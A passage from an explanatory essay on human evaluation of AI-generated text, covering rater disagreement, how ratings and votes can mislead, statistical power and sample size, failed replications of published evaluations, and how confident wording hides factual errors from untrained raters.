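Citation precision hardly changed. One likely reason is that the experts picked which claims to check, and the judge often checked different ones. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked the same claims as the judge. They agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim, and 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support.

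Raters may not judge each quality independently, even when asked about each one separately. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither should depend on the prompt. A bad first impression probably affected their other judgments.

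The judge's overall score matched the near-experts on 65% of pairs and the deep experts on only 57%, whereas a good judge might be expected to agree more with experts who know more. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a competent general researcher more than a specialist, but these percentages are weak evidence for that. An 8-point gap between samples of 60 and 75 pairs could easily be chance, and the two rounds used different questions and slightly different sets of experts and systems.

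A second follow-up supports the idea better. The experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. They kept their own view in 15 to 17% of cases, whether the questions were their own or merely near their field. They more often accepted the judge's view on questions near their field, and more often called the difference a matter of opinion on their own questions.

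The experts' scores also suggest that people like Nora and Sam exist. One expert's preferences followed their own scores for relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. But each expert ranked only five or ten sets of reports in these rounds, so the estimates of how much each quality mattered to each expert are rough.

### Why agreement depends on the systems compared

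The 55% agreement between experts also depends on which systems were in the study. Hwang and colleagues recalculated it for smaller groups of systems that were close in quality or far apart, based on the experts' final ranking.

| Systems compared | Experts agreed with each other | Judge agreed with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Best, middle and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
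| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

If guide B had been at least as good as guide A on every quality and better on some, Nora and Sam would both have chosen it. The weight a rater gives each quality affects the choice only when each text is better on at least one, which happens more often when the systems are close in quality. Small differences are also easier to overlook, and some raters will call the comparison a tie.

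Similarly, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) found in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* that experts agreed with each other more when comparing a popular human answer with a less popular one than when comparing a human answer with a model's.

Agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Adding one poor system can raise agreement without making the raters more careful or the judge more accurate. High overall agreement may also be a poor guide to agreement on the comparison developers care about most, usually between a new system and the best existing one. In this study, the judge agreed with the experts on 84% of pairs from the best and worst systems, but on only 43% of pairs from the top two.

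### What ratings and votes assume about raters

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that both ratings and votes can misrepresent what raters want. They borrow a framework from economics, in which a system is like a lottery because users don't know which text they will get. A text's utility is the value a rater places on it. Averaging a rater's scores treats each score as a utility and assumes the rater prefers whichever system has the higher average.

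The first objection is to coarse scales. Suppose a rater values texts anywhere from 0 to 5 but has to round up to a whole number. System X's texts are all worth 3.0 and get a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. X's texts are worth more on average (3.0 against 2.6), but Y gets the higher average rating (3.5 against 3).

The proof correctly shows that ratings can reverse a preference, especially between nearly equal systems, but not how often this happens. A reversal occurs only if rounding favours the worse system by more than the real gap between the two. When both systems produce texts of widely varying quality, rounding up adds about half a point to each, so their order usually stays the same.

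Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's second objection is that raters use scales differently, even continuous ones. They cite a proof that averaging across raters works if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible texts and gives those the same two values. Translators might agree if given examples of a perfect and a terrible translation, but readers will never agree on the best possible story. They conclude that researchers shouldn't average ratings of open-ended writing.

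The proof shows that shared endpoints are enough, but not that they are necessary. If every rater scores both systems, a habit of scoring everything high or low cancels out, but a habit of using more of the scale does not. Suppose one rater prefers system A by 60 points out of 100, and two others prefer system B by 10 points each. The average favours A and the vote favours B. The average is right if the first rater cares that much more, and wrong if she just likes extreme scores, but the scores don't show which is true. So this part of the argument shows that the average may be wrong, but not that averaging is always a mistake.

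The objection to votes is simpler, and I think it is the strongest of the three.

A system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice. If a chatbot gave a slightly better answer than its competitor in 95 of 100 comparisons and dangerous advice in the other five, its win rate would be 95%. Average ratings have a milder form of the same problem, because on a 1-to-5 scale a dangerous answer can score at most four points below a perfect one.

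Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose showing each rater several texts from two systems and asking for the percentage chance that one system writes better than the other. They tried this with 90 online workers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early LLM. They expected each model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model, and people to tie with the largest. The new method produced all five expected results, while ratings from 1 to 5 produced two of them.

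The experiment is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. The ratings put all four models in the expected order, although two of the gaps weren't statistically significant. They also favoured the largest model over people, which the paper treats as a likely error because earlier readers couldn't tell the two apart. But readers can prefer one writer's stories without being able to tell who wrote them. The experiment didn't include pairwise votes, so it provides no evidence about them.

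Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also want to keep the overall question. No formula for combining qualities suits everyone, so they would have raters judge each quality and state an overall preference. Xu and colleagues instead recommend moving away from a single overall score.

### When an overall choice works better than a checklist

Breaking quality into parts can lose information too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed an LLM to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers judged the answers. On some tasks a lawyer chose between two answers, and on others the lawyer scored each answer against a checklist that legal experts had written.

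The lawyers favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist totals. A typical choice took 1.9 minutes and a typical checklist 4.7. Pooling the lawyers' choices on each task gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the checklists. On about three quarters of the individual checklist comparisons, answers from different levels got the same score, so the checklists may have covered the wrong things.

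However, the better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the choices would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the checklists' unadjusted 54%. The length effect may not all be bias, because longer legal answers can cover more exceptions and so may really be better. Even so, it weakens the study's evidence for overall choices.

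### Different needs or just noise

If two raters disagree because they need different things, a majority vote hides that difference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two large collections of human preferences. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

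Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. They noted differences in length in 38% and 44% of cases, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, so it's easy to see why people would disagree. But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters, so some of the disagreement may still have been due to carelessness.

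Predicting individual raters' choices gives better evidence that raters have different preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a few choices by each rater to estimate how much that person cared about particular features of an answer. These estimates improved predictions of the same person's other choices, which wouldn't have happened if raters had differed only by chance.

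Movva and colleagues also found opposite preferences in different collections. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while raters in two other collections disliked them. On Arena, refusals won 31 percentage points less often than other answers of the same length. In a collection from Anthropic, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often than refusals. Pooling such collections mixes the votes of people who want different things.

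Some researchers collect preferences because people weigh qualities differently. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) asked 16 raters to consider four qualities but deliberately set no weights, to capture how people trade them off. It then took a majority vote of at least three raters per pair, which discards much of that information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each rater's votes instead of only the combined result.

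The same person may also score the same text differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In that dataset, when one person scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. In another dataset, raters judged how harmful requests were, and the scores for two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs.

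Asking the same people again is therefore a useful test. If Nora still chooses guide B and Sam still chooses guide A, their disagreement probably reflects what they want. If their answers change, at least part of the disagreement is noise. But repeating the question can't show whether they understood it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three could answer consistently while judging different things, in which case the question would need to be clearer.

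## How small samples limit the conclusions

System A won 12 of the kitchenware shop's 20 items. If the two chatbots were equally good, one of them would win 12 or more about half the time. Researchers usually rule out luck only if equal systems would produce a result at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time. With 20 items, that requires a score of at least 15 to 5. Most published studies are bigger than the shop's, but many are too small to tell two good systems apart.

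### The size of a typical study

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main natural language processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. Three LLMs picked out 1,891 in which people had judged long generated texts. The researchers read 284 of these in full, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked them against 20 criteria for reporting a human evaluation, such as whether the paper reports how many raters took part, what they were paid and what instructions they received.

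Not every criterion applies to every study, so they expected most papers to meet 15 or 16. The median was seven, even though they gave credit for any information at all.

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Texts judged | Median 170, ranging from 10 to 23,040 |
| Raters | Median 3 |
| Papers that report the number of texts | 85% |
| Papers that report the number of raters | 77% |
| Papers that report agreement between raters | 46% |
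| Papers that report a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Papers that chose the number of texts with a power analysis | None |
| Papers that use pairwise comparison | 22% |

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. In a power analysis, researchers calculate before the study starts how many votes they need to make that chance acceptably high. Without one, they can easily spend their whole budget on a study that was unlikely to detect the difference.

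The two medians cover only the papers that report those numbers, and 170 is the number of different texts, not of votes. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because five people divided the papers among themselves. In a test on five papers, the three assistants matched the two lead researchers on 81% of yes/no questions. Such disagreements could shift the 46% by several points, but a practice counted at zero is still unlikely to be common.

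### What 170 votes can show

Suppose a study collects 170 pairwise votes, each from a different rater on a different item. The votes are then independent, meaning that one vote doesn't help to predict another once the overall win rate is known. The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 170 votes and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points. If system A wins 55% of the votes, its true win rate (the share it would get from unlimited votes) could plausibly be anywhere from 47.5% to 62.5%. That range includes 50%, so the study hasn't established which system is better. A would need about 57.5% of the votes for the study to show that it is better.

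But a true win rate of 57.5% isn't enough to make the study likely to succeed. In half of all such studies, A's share of the votes would fall below 57.5% by chance, and the researchers would miss a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and with 170 votes they reach it only if the true win rate is near 61%. The number of votes for 80% power is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

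| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Power with 170 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | 8% |
| 55% | about 780 | 25% |
| 60% | about 190 | 75% |
| 70% | about 50 | over 99% |
| 80% | about 20 | over 99% |

Halving the difference between two models roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. In November 2026, Arena's first-ranked model would win about 54% of votes against its tenth-ranked model. A team that wanted to confirm this lead with its own raters would need about 1,200 votes.

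Low power also exaggerates the differences that researchers find. If A's true win rate is 55%, only about a quarter of studies with 170 votes will find a statistically significant lead, and all of those will put A's win rate at 57.5% or more. If the other three quarters go unpublished, readers will see only the inflated figures. A study that finds no significant lead doesn't show that the systems are equally good, since about three quarters of studies this size would miss A's lead.

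The same arithmetic applies when researchers use people's labels to check an LLM judge. If the judge matches people on 80% of 170 texts, the margin of error is 6 points, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 74% to 86%. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human evaluation this way.

### Thirteen sources and 300 votes

The margin of error grows when researchers spread the votes over many systems. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) tested twelve language models, most of which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of adding one word at a time. Nine raters saw the first 35 words of two anonymous texts and chose the one that read more naturally, or skipped the pair if they couldn't decide. Real web pages were a thirteenth source, so there were 78 possible pairs of sources.

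The study kept 300 votes, an average of fewer than four per pair of sources, though each source took part in 41 to 49 comparisons. With 45 votes, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 15 percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the margin of error on each rating is roughly 100 Elo points.

The human ratings ran from 1,349 to 1,628. The margin of error for the difference between two ratings is about 140 points, which is larger than for either rating alone because both contain errors. The top model is therefore distinguishable from the bottom one. But neighbours in the ranking were at most 57 points apart, and the real web pages came third, 73 points behind the leader, so the ratings don't show that two of the models write better than people, even in 35-word openings.

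Franca and Tong acknowledge this limit and advise reading the human ratings as "broad tiers". They use the ratings mainly to check four LLM judges. The judge they recommend had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the judge's errors and some must come from noise in the human ratings, but the correlation doesn't show how much comes from each.

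Shrinking the margin from 100 points to 10 would take a hundred times as many votes, or about 4,500 per source. Arena's leader in November 2026 had a margin of 10 points with 4,262 votes, which is consistent with this estimate.

### Why three people's votes are not independent

All these calculations assume independent votes. In a typical study, a few people each vote many times and several of them vote on the same items, so the real margins of error are wider.

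The shop's three raters cast 60 votes, but on only 20 questions. If one of A's answers is plainly wrong, all three raters will probably vote against it, and the second and third votes add little. The first two raters had a kappa of 0.38. Treating this as the correlation between any two votes on the same item, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is:

60 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.38) ≈ 34

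The margin of error is about 17 points, compared with 13 for 60 independent votes. If the raters had agreed perfectly, their 60 votes would have given only as much information as 20 independent ones. High agreement is a sign of reliability, but it also means that extra votes on the same items add less information.

Votes by the same person are related too. A rater who likes long answers will carry that taste into every vote. Suppose people on the whole have no preference between A and B, but individuals do. Across the population, the share of votes that a person would give to A averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If every vote concerns a new item, the variance of the measured win rate is:

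variance = 0.10² / (number of raters) + 0.24 / (total number of votes)

The margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. More texts shrink the second term but leave the first one alone.

| Raters | Votes by each | Total votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 | 510 | 12.1 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 11.5 points |
| 30 | 17 | 510 | 5.6 points |
| 170 | 1 | 170 | 7.5 points |

Three raters who cast 3,000 votes give a less precise estimate than 170 raters who cast one each. With only three raters, the margin of error would never fall below 11.3 points, however many texts they judged, because the extra votes would only measure those three people's tastes more precisely.

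An ordinary significance test on the 510 votes in the first row would ignore this and use a margin of 4.3 points. It would declare a winner in almost half of such studies, even though people on the whole have no preference. (The choice of test has also caused a dispute in research on reference bias, the tendency to score a text by its likeness to a reference.)

The standard deviation of 10 points is invented. A small sample is less of a problem if raters have similar tastes, and it isn't a problem if the study is only about the people who took part. For example, a law firm choosing a drafting tool for its three lawyers can ask those three. Most papers, however, make claims about readers or users in general.

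Adding raters doesn't replace adding texts. If a thousand people judged the answers to the shop's 20 questions, the shop would know very precisely which chatbot people prefer on those questions, but little more than before about which they would prefer on next month's emails.

### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

Margins of error estimate how much results should vary from one study to the next, but repeating a study shows the actual variation, including variation from causes that no formula covers. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) set out to repeat studies systematically for ReproHum, a project in which a network of laboratories repeats published human evaluations.

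Researchers searched two leading venues for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned both "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They excluded papers with no suitable evaluation and those whose evaluations would cost more than $2,000 to repeat or require specialists such as doctors, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information for another team to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers, even the number of raters was unclear.

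The team contacted the researchers who wrote the 116 papers. Only 39% replied, even after reminders, and many of those couldn't help. The most common reason was that the person who ran the study, usually a graduate student, had left and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with full details for 20 experiments from 15 of the 116 papers (13%).

The researchers chose six of the experiments to repeat and found flaws in five while preparing. They gave up their original plan because repeating a flawed experiment exactly would reproduce its mistakes, while correcting it would make it a different experiment. Instead, they decided to standardise each experiment, fix it where necessary, and have two laboratories run the new version.

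A companion paper suggests that the 5% wasn't peculiar to that selection. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) drew 20 other papers at random and again found enough public information in only one (5%). They estimate that authors' help would raise the share to about 20%. While collecting details, they had also found flaws such as reporting mistakes, script errors and changes that researchers improvised during an experiment. A larger sample corrects none of these. For example, if a script shows raters the wrong system's texts, collecting more votes makes the wrong result look more certain.

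Thomson, Reiter and Belz wrote a separate article about such flaws in 2024. In *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, a blog post about the article, Reiter (2024) blames the flaws on a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments, and suggests that journals start by changing how they review papers. Reiter suspects that evaluations with automatic scores may be just as flawed, though the three researchers examined only human evaluations.

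The repeats gave mixed results. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collected results from laboratories that had separately repeated the same experiments. In one experiment, by Feng and colleagues (2021), four people scored meeting summaries from 1 to 5, with ten summaries per system. The reference summaries averaged 4.70. In one repeat they averaged 4.60, and 18 of the 21 pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the original study. In the other they averaged 2.40, and only 12 pairs matched, barely more than the 10.5 expected by chance. A team that ran only one repeat would have judged the original finding very differently depending on which one it ran.

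Results from pairwise votes can also fail to replicate. Liu and colleagues (2021) had raters compare the fluency of a new system's texts with those of four others. When two laboratories later repeated the comparisons, each confirmed only two of the four results, and their findings agreed more with each other than with the original study.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest results, covering eight new repeats of six experiments. This is probably the last round of the series.

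| What raters judged | Raters in the original and in each repeat | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | Unknown; 120; 120 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| How informative a summary in another language is | 7; 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5; 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a change of style keeps the meaning | 6; 6 | 6 of 15 |
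| Overall quality of summaries | 4; 4; 4 | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains errors | 2; 2 | 1 of 3 |

Altogether, 29 of 41 pairs (71%) kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. The pairs that changed order were concentrated in a few experiments. In the experiment on changes of style, the system that scored highest in the original, with 90 points out of 100, scored lowest in the repeat, with 46. In the experiment on overall quality, the two systems had close average ranks in the original, 1.38 and 1.57, and one repeat reversed them by 0.03, a difference too small for four raters to settle.

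An experiment on scientific definitions by August and colleagues (2022) clearly shows why more texts can't make up for too few raters. Two people checked 300 definitions and could look things up online. Both found an error in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. When two other people did the same job, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems almost disappeared. The sample of texts was large enough to rule out chance in which definitions were chosen, so the results must have changed mainly because the two pairs of raters judged differently.

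### Do more raters give steadier results?

Belz and colleagues also pooled results from 2023 to 2025, covering 26 sets of scores. They measured how much a system's score varied between the original and the repeats, as a percentage of its average score, and corrected for the small number of runs. As a rule of thumb, they consider variation up to about 10% good and over about 30% poor.

Studies with more raters tended to vary less. Of the 14 sets with at least seven raters in every run, 13 had variation below 23%. The exception, with variation of 85%, had more than 130 raters in every run counting the facts a text got wrong. The two sets with the highest variation both used counting, perhaps partly because errors are few and any change to a small average is large in percentage terms.

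This pattern is encouraging but doesn't prove that extra raters were the cause. Many of the studies with over a hundred raters also asked for a simple choice between two texts, and choices varied less than scores overall (16% compared with 23%). Belz and colleagues also noticed that mentally demanding tasks gave less stable results. To separate these causes, a study would have to vary the number of raters while keeping the question and texts the same.

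When two human studies disagreed, Belz and colleagues gave the raters' task to LLMs to see which study they would agree with. On the scientific definitions, the LLMs ranked the three systems in the same order as the original study. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original was closer to the truth, but stress that the second pair of raters may have been unusual without being careless. The method is useful when nobody can afford a third human study, but it uses LLMs to check human raters, the reverse of the usual practice. A bias that the LLMs share with the first pair of raters would also produce the same result.

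### When a small study is enough

Some differences are large enough to detect with few votes. If one system's answer is better 80% of the time and raters can see the difference, about 20 independent votes are enough. A developer checking whether a new version has broken something may not need 780 votes.

Using experts strengthens this reply, because they can make the difference between systems easier to detect. Suppose system A's answer is better on 80% of items. An expert who recognises the better answer 95% of the time will vote for A on 77% of items, and about 25 such votes give 80% power. An untrained rater who recognises it only 60% of the time will vote for A on 56% of items, and the study needs about 540 votes for the same power. Hiring one expert may cost less than hiring twenty untrained raters.

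Several small studies gave similar results when repeated. Lin and colleagues' study and its two repeats each used three raters, and the scores for three different qualities varied by less than 10%. In the study of summaries in another language, seven raters gave the reference summaries a score of 0.26 and the best system 0.06, and seven other raters gave them 0.25 and 0.08. These repeats don't show whether the raters' expertise made the results consistent, because nobody ran the same studies with untrained raters.

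A small study can also be enough to show that something happens. If one cook finds that system A tells customers to throw away rusty pans, the shop can fix the problem without a significance test. Showing that a fault is rare is much harder. A system that makes no dangerous mistake in 170 answers could still make one in about 1.7% of its answers.

Researchers don't know beforehand whether the true difference between systems is large, and two people's votes may show a large difference when the true one is small. In August and colleagues' study, the original pair of raters and two later pairs all ranked the three systems in the same order for fluency, although the later pairs gave lower scores. For factual errors, the first pair found a much bigger difference than many studies report, but the second pair found almost none. The researchers could not have told from the first pair's results which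 of the two findings later raters would reproduce. Having a second pair read just 30 definitions from each system would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

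## Errors that raters miss and surface features that sway them

A rater can see within seconds that system A's answer to the kitchenware shop's customer is well written and sounds confident. It takes the rater longer to discover that the advice to throw away a rusty pan is wrong, because that requires knowing about cast iron or looking it up.

Suppose every answer contains ten statements and a rater has time to check two of them, picked at random. If one statement is false, the rater will find it 20% of the time. If 40% of system A's answers and 10% of system B's contain one false statement, the rater will find a fault in 8% of A's answers and 2% of B's, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to 6. When the rater finds no fault, they can only go by grammar, length, layout and tone, which are quick to see.

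Judging systems by grammar alone used to work fairly well, because a system that garbled its grammar usually garbled its facts too. Once every system writes fluently, grammar no longer separates accurate systems from inaccurate ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) raises this problem for translation. The studies that had justified hiring online workers as raters tested them on older, weaker systems, and their findings may not hold for better ones.

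### What untrained readers look at

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether ordinary readers could tell a machine's writing from a person's. They collected stories, local news articles and recipes by people, and generated others with GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3. They cut every text off soon after 100 words. Then 780 online workers read five texts apiece and said whether a person or a machine had written each one.

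Workers judging whether texts were written by a person or by GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, accuracy was 49.9%, the same as guessing. Workers were hardly less confident with GPT-3, though, choosing "definitely" over "possibly" about half the time with both models.

The researchers sorted 150 of the workers' explanations. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. Workers often gave the same reason for opposite verdicts. For example, some took a spelling mistake as a sign that a person wrote the text, while others took it as a sign of a machine.

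Clark and colleagues also tried three kinds of short training on new groups of workers. Telling them which features to watch for raised accuracy to 52%, and showing them pairs of human and machine texts raised it to 53%. Giving them three practice texts with the right answers explained raised it to 55%, the only clear improvement over no training. The practice texts also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, to 50%. But the training raised confidence more than accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%.

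Untrained readers have almost no hope of detecting text from models later than GPT-3, which write better, but long practice helps much more than three examples. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested five such people on 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. These readers had learned the words and sentence patterns that LLMs overuse.

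Recognising a machine's style is a different skill from judging quality. A reader who can't tell who wrote a recipe may still notice that it lists eggs but never uses them. The workers' reasons are therefore more relevant to evaluation than their 49.9% accuracy. If people looking hard for signs of a machine focus mostly on spelling and tone, people asked for a quick quality score may well do the same.

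### What professional translators see

Translation allows a more direct test, because professional translators can compare a translation with its source and point to the mistakes. The official ranking at the 2020 WMT contest came from scores between 0 and 100. Online workers gave the scores for Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators gave them for English to German.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate the leading entries alongside human translations. For each language pair, six translators marked errors in ten versions of the test texts, with three of them reading each passage. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a small punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to mark.

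This changed both the raters and the format, so Freitag and colleagues also had online workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on one scale from 0 to 6. Here are some of the results for English to German. In the last column, lower is better.

| Translation | Official place (of 10) | Online workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Error points per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
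| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P (a free rewording) | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (fewest error points of the machines) | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A (most error points) | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The online workers' average scores for all ten versions were within half a point of each other. The professionals' average scores spread over 1.84 points on the same scale, four times as far. Both groups scored the best human translation about equally, but the professionals scored the weakest machine translation 1.5 points lower than the workers did, apparently because the workers missed many of its mistakes.

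Human P was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. It came last in the official ranking, but the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less skilled raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. The official result fits this conclusion only loosely, because some of the official raters were translators themselves and the online workers ranked Human P fifth.

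For Chinese to English, the paper reports a negative correlation between the official ranking and the professionals' error marking, as if the official raters had preferred the worse translations. The correlation is negative because of one entry, the only human translation the official raters saw. They ranked it last of nine, while the professionals ranked it ahead of every machine. Without it, the two rankings agree on 18 of the 28 pairs of systems, slightly more than the 14 expected by chance. The official raters' lack of skill may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because they compared each translation with an English reference and never saw the Chinese text.

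The scores from 0 to 6 show that expertise matters even without error marking. The professionals again rated every human translation above every machine translation, while the online workers rated a machine translation highest for Chinese to English. Error marking widened the gap between human and machine translations further, perhaps because a rater who has to point to a mistake can't lower a translation's score only because it is less literal.

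Professional translators now judge the translations at WMT. For most language pairs in 2025, they marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Human translations no longer had the clear lead they held in 2020. They reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations also contained errors, and that the raters' tastes in style may have affected the results.

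The method also has a blind spot of its own. Fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text in that contest. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that a translation with no marked errors can score well even if it loses the author's voice, because the raters' task was to find faults. (The fiction was also easier, since the organisers had deliberately picked difficult texts for most other categories.)

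### How much the professionals miss

Even professionals overlook many errors on a first reading. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked translators to recheck texts they had already marked for errors, with their earlier marks in front of them. For every 100 errors marked the first time, they added 30 in Chinese-to-English translations and 41 in English-to-German, and deleted only 10 or 11. If the second reading was right, the first had caught roughly 70 to 75% of the errors that the same person found in the end.

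A second reader added even more, 55 to 59 errors per 100, but also deleted over 20. Some of those changes are differences of opinion. To check whether the extra reading improved the marks or just added more, Riley and colleagues compared separate groups of translators. Marks from two groups overlapped more after both sets had a second reading. In Chinese to English, a score for matching passages rose from about 0.31 to 0.36 or 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The second reading helps, but trained translators still disagree a lot about where the errors are.

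Better instructions can also make raters find more errors. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, gave professional translators clearer guidelines, a fuller tutorial and a scale with a description of each level. Raters then marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, and spent 167 seconds on each passage instead of 151.

The main proposal was to show raters several translations of the same text side by side, in the expectation that a mistake in one would alert them to similar mistakes in the others. In a test with ten English-to-Japanese translations, showing three at a time cut rating time from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per passage. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same passage also fell, from 20 points to 17.

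But the raters marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and all ten translations got higher average scores. The raters may have left out trivial complaints once they could see the alternatives, or they may have read each translation less closely. The study shows that comparing three translations at once is cheaper and more consistent, but gives no evidence that raters miss fewer errors. The method is spreading anyway. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' report on the 2026 contest under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

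Time alone is a poor measure of how carefully people read. In the 2025 contest, the average time per passage ranged from 23 seconds for Ukrainian to 101 for Italian, and Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict how well raters agreed. Agreement ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. As in Hwang and colleagues' study, the gaps between the systems probably affected agreement. In Arabic, the systems' average scores ranged from below 1 to 77 out of 100, while in Chinese, where agreement was 0.23, the ten best all scored between 83 and 89.

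### Confident answers look more accurate

Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with particular errors and showed that factual mistakes lowered a text's score much less than a refusal did. They ran a second experiment on tone to test whether raters can find factual errors at all when a text is written confidently.

They generated 1,500 texts from five models, adding one of four hidden instructions to the prompt or leaving it unchanged. The instructions told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, to be cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use short words fit for a child. One group of online workers gave overall scores, a second looked for seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each text was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

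Changing a model's tone may also change how many mistakes it makes, so Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
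| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Across the first three rows, the workers' and researchers' counts of factual errors move in opposite directions. The workers found less than a third as many errors in assertive texts as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. The workers missed errors in every row, but they reported more than half as many as the researchers did in cautious texts and about a tenth as many in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for texts that misreported the source. The workers' rate fell from 8.5% for cautious texts to 2.6% for assertive ones, while the researchers' rate rose from 14.6% to 19.3%. Complex language had no clear effect on how the workers judged the facts.

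The researchers' own percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and with samples this small the difference could be chance. Even a real difference could be explained by the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The large gap between workers and researchers on assertive texts is much less likely to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

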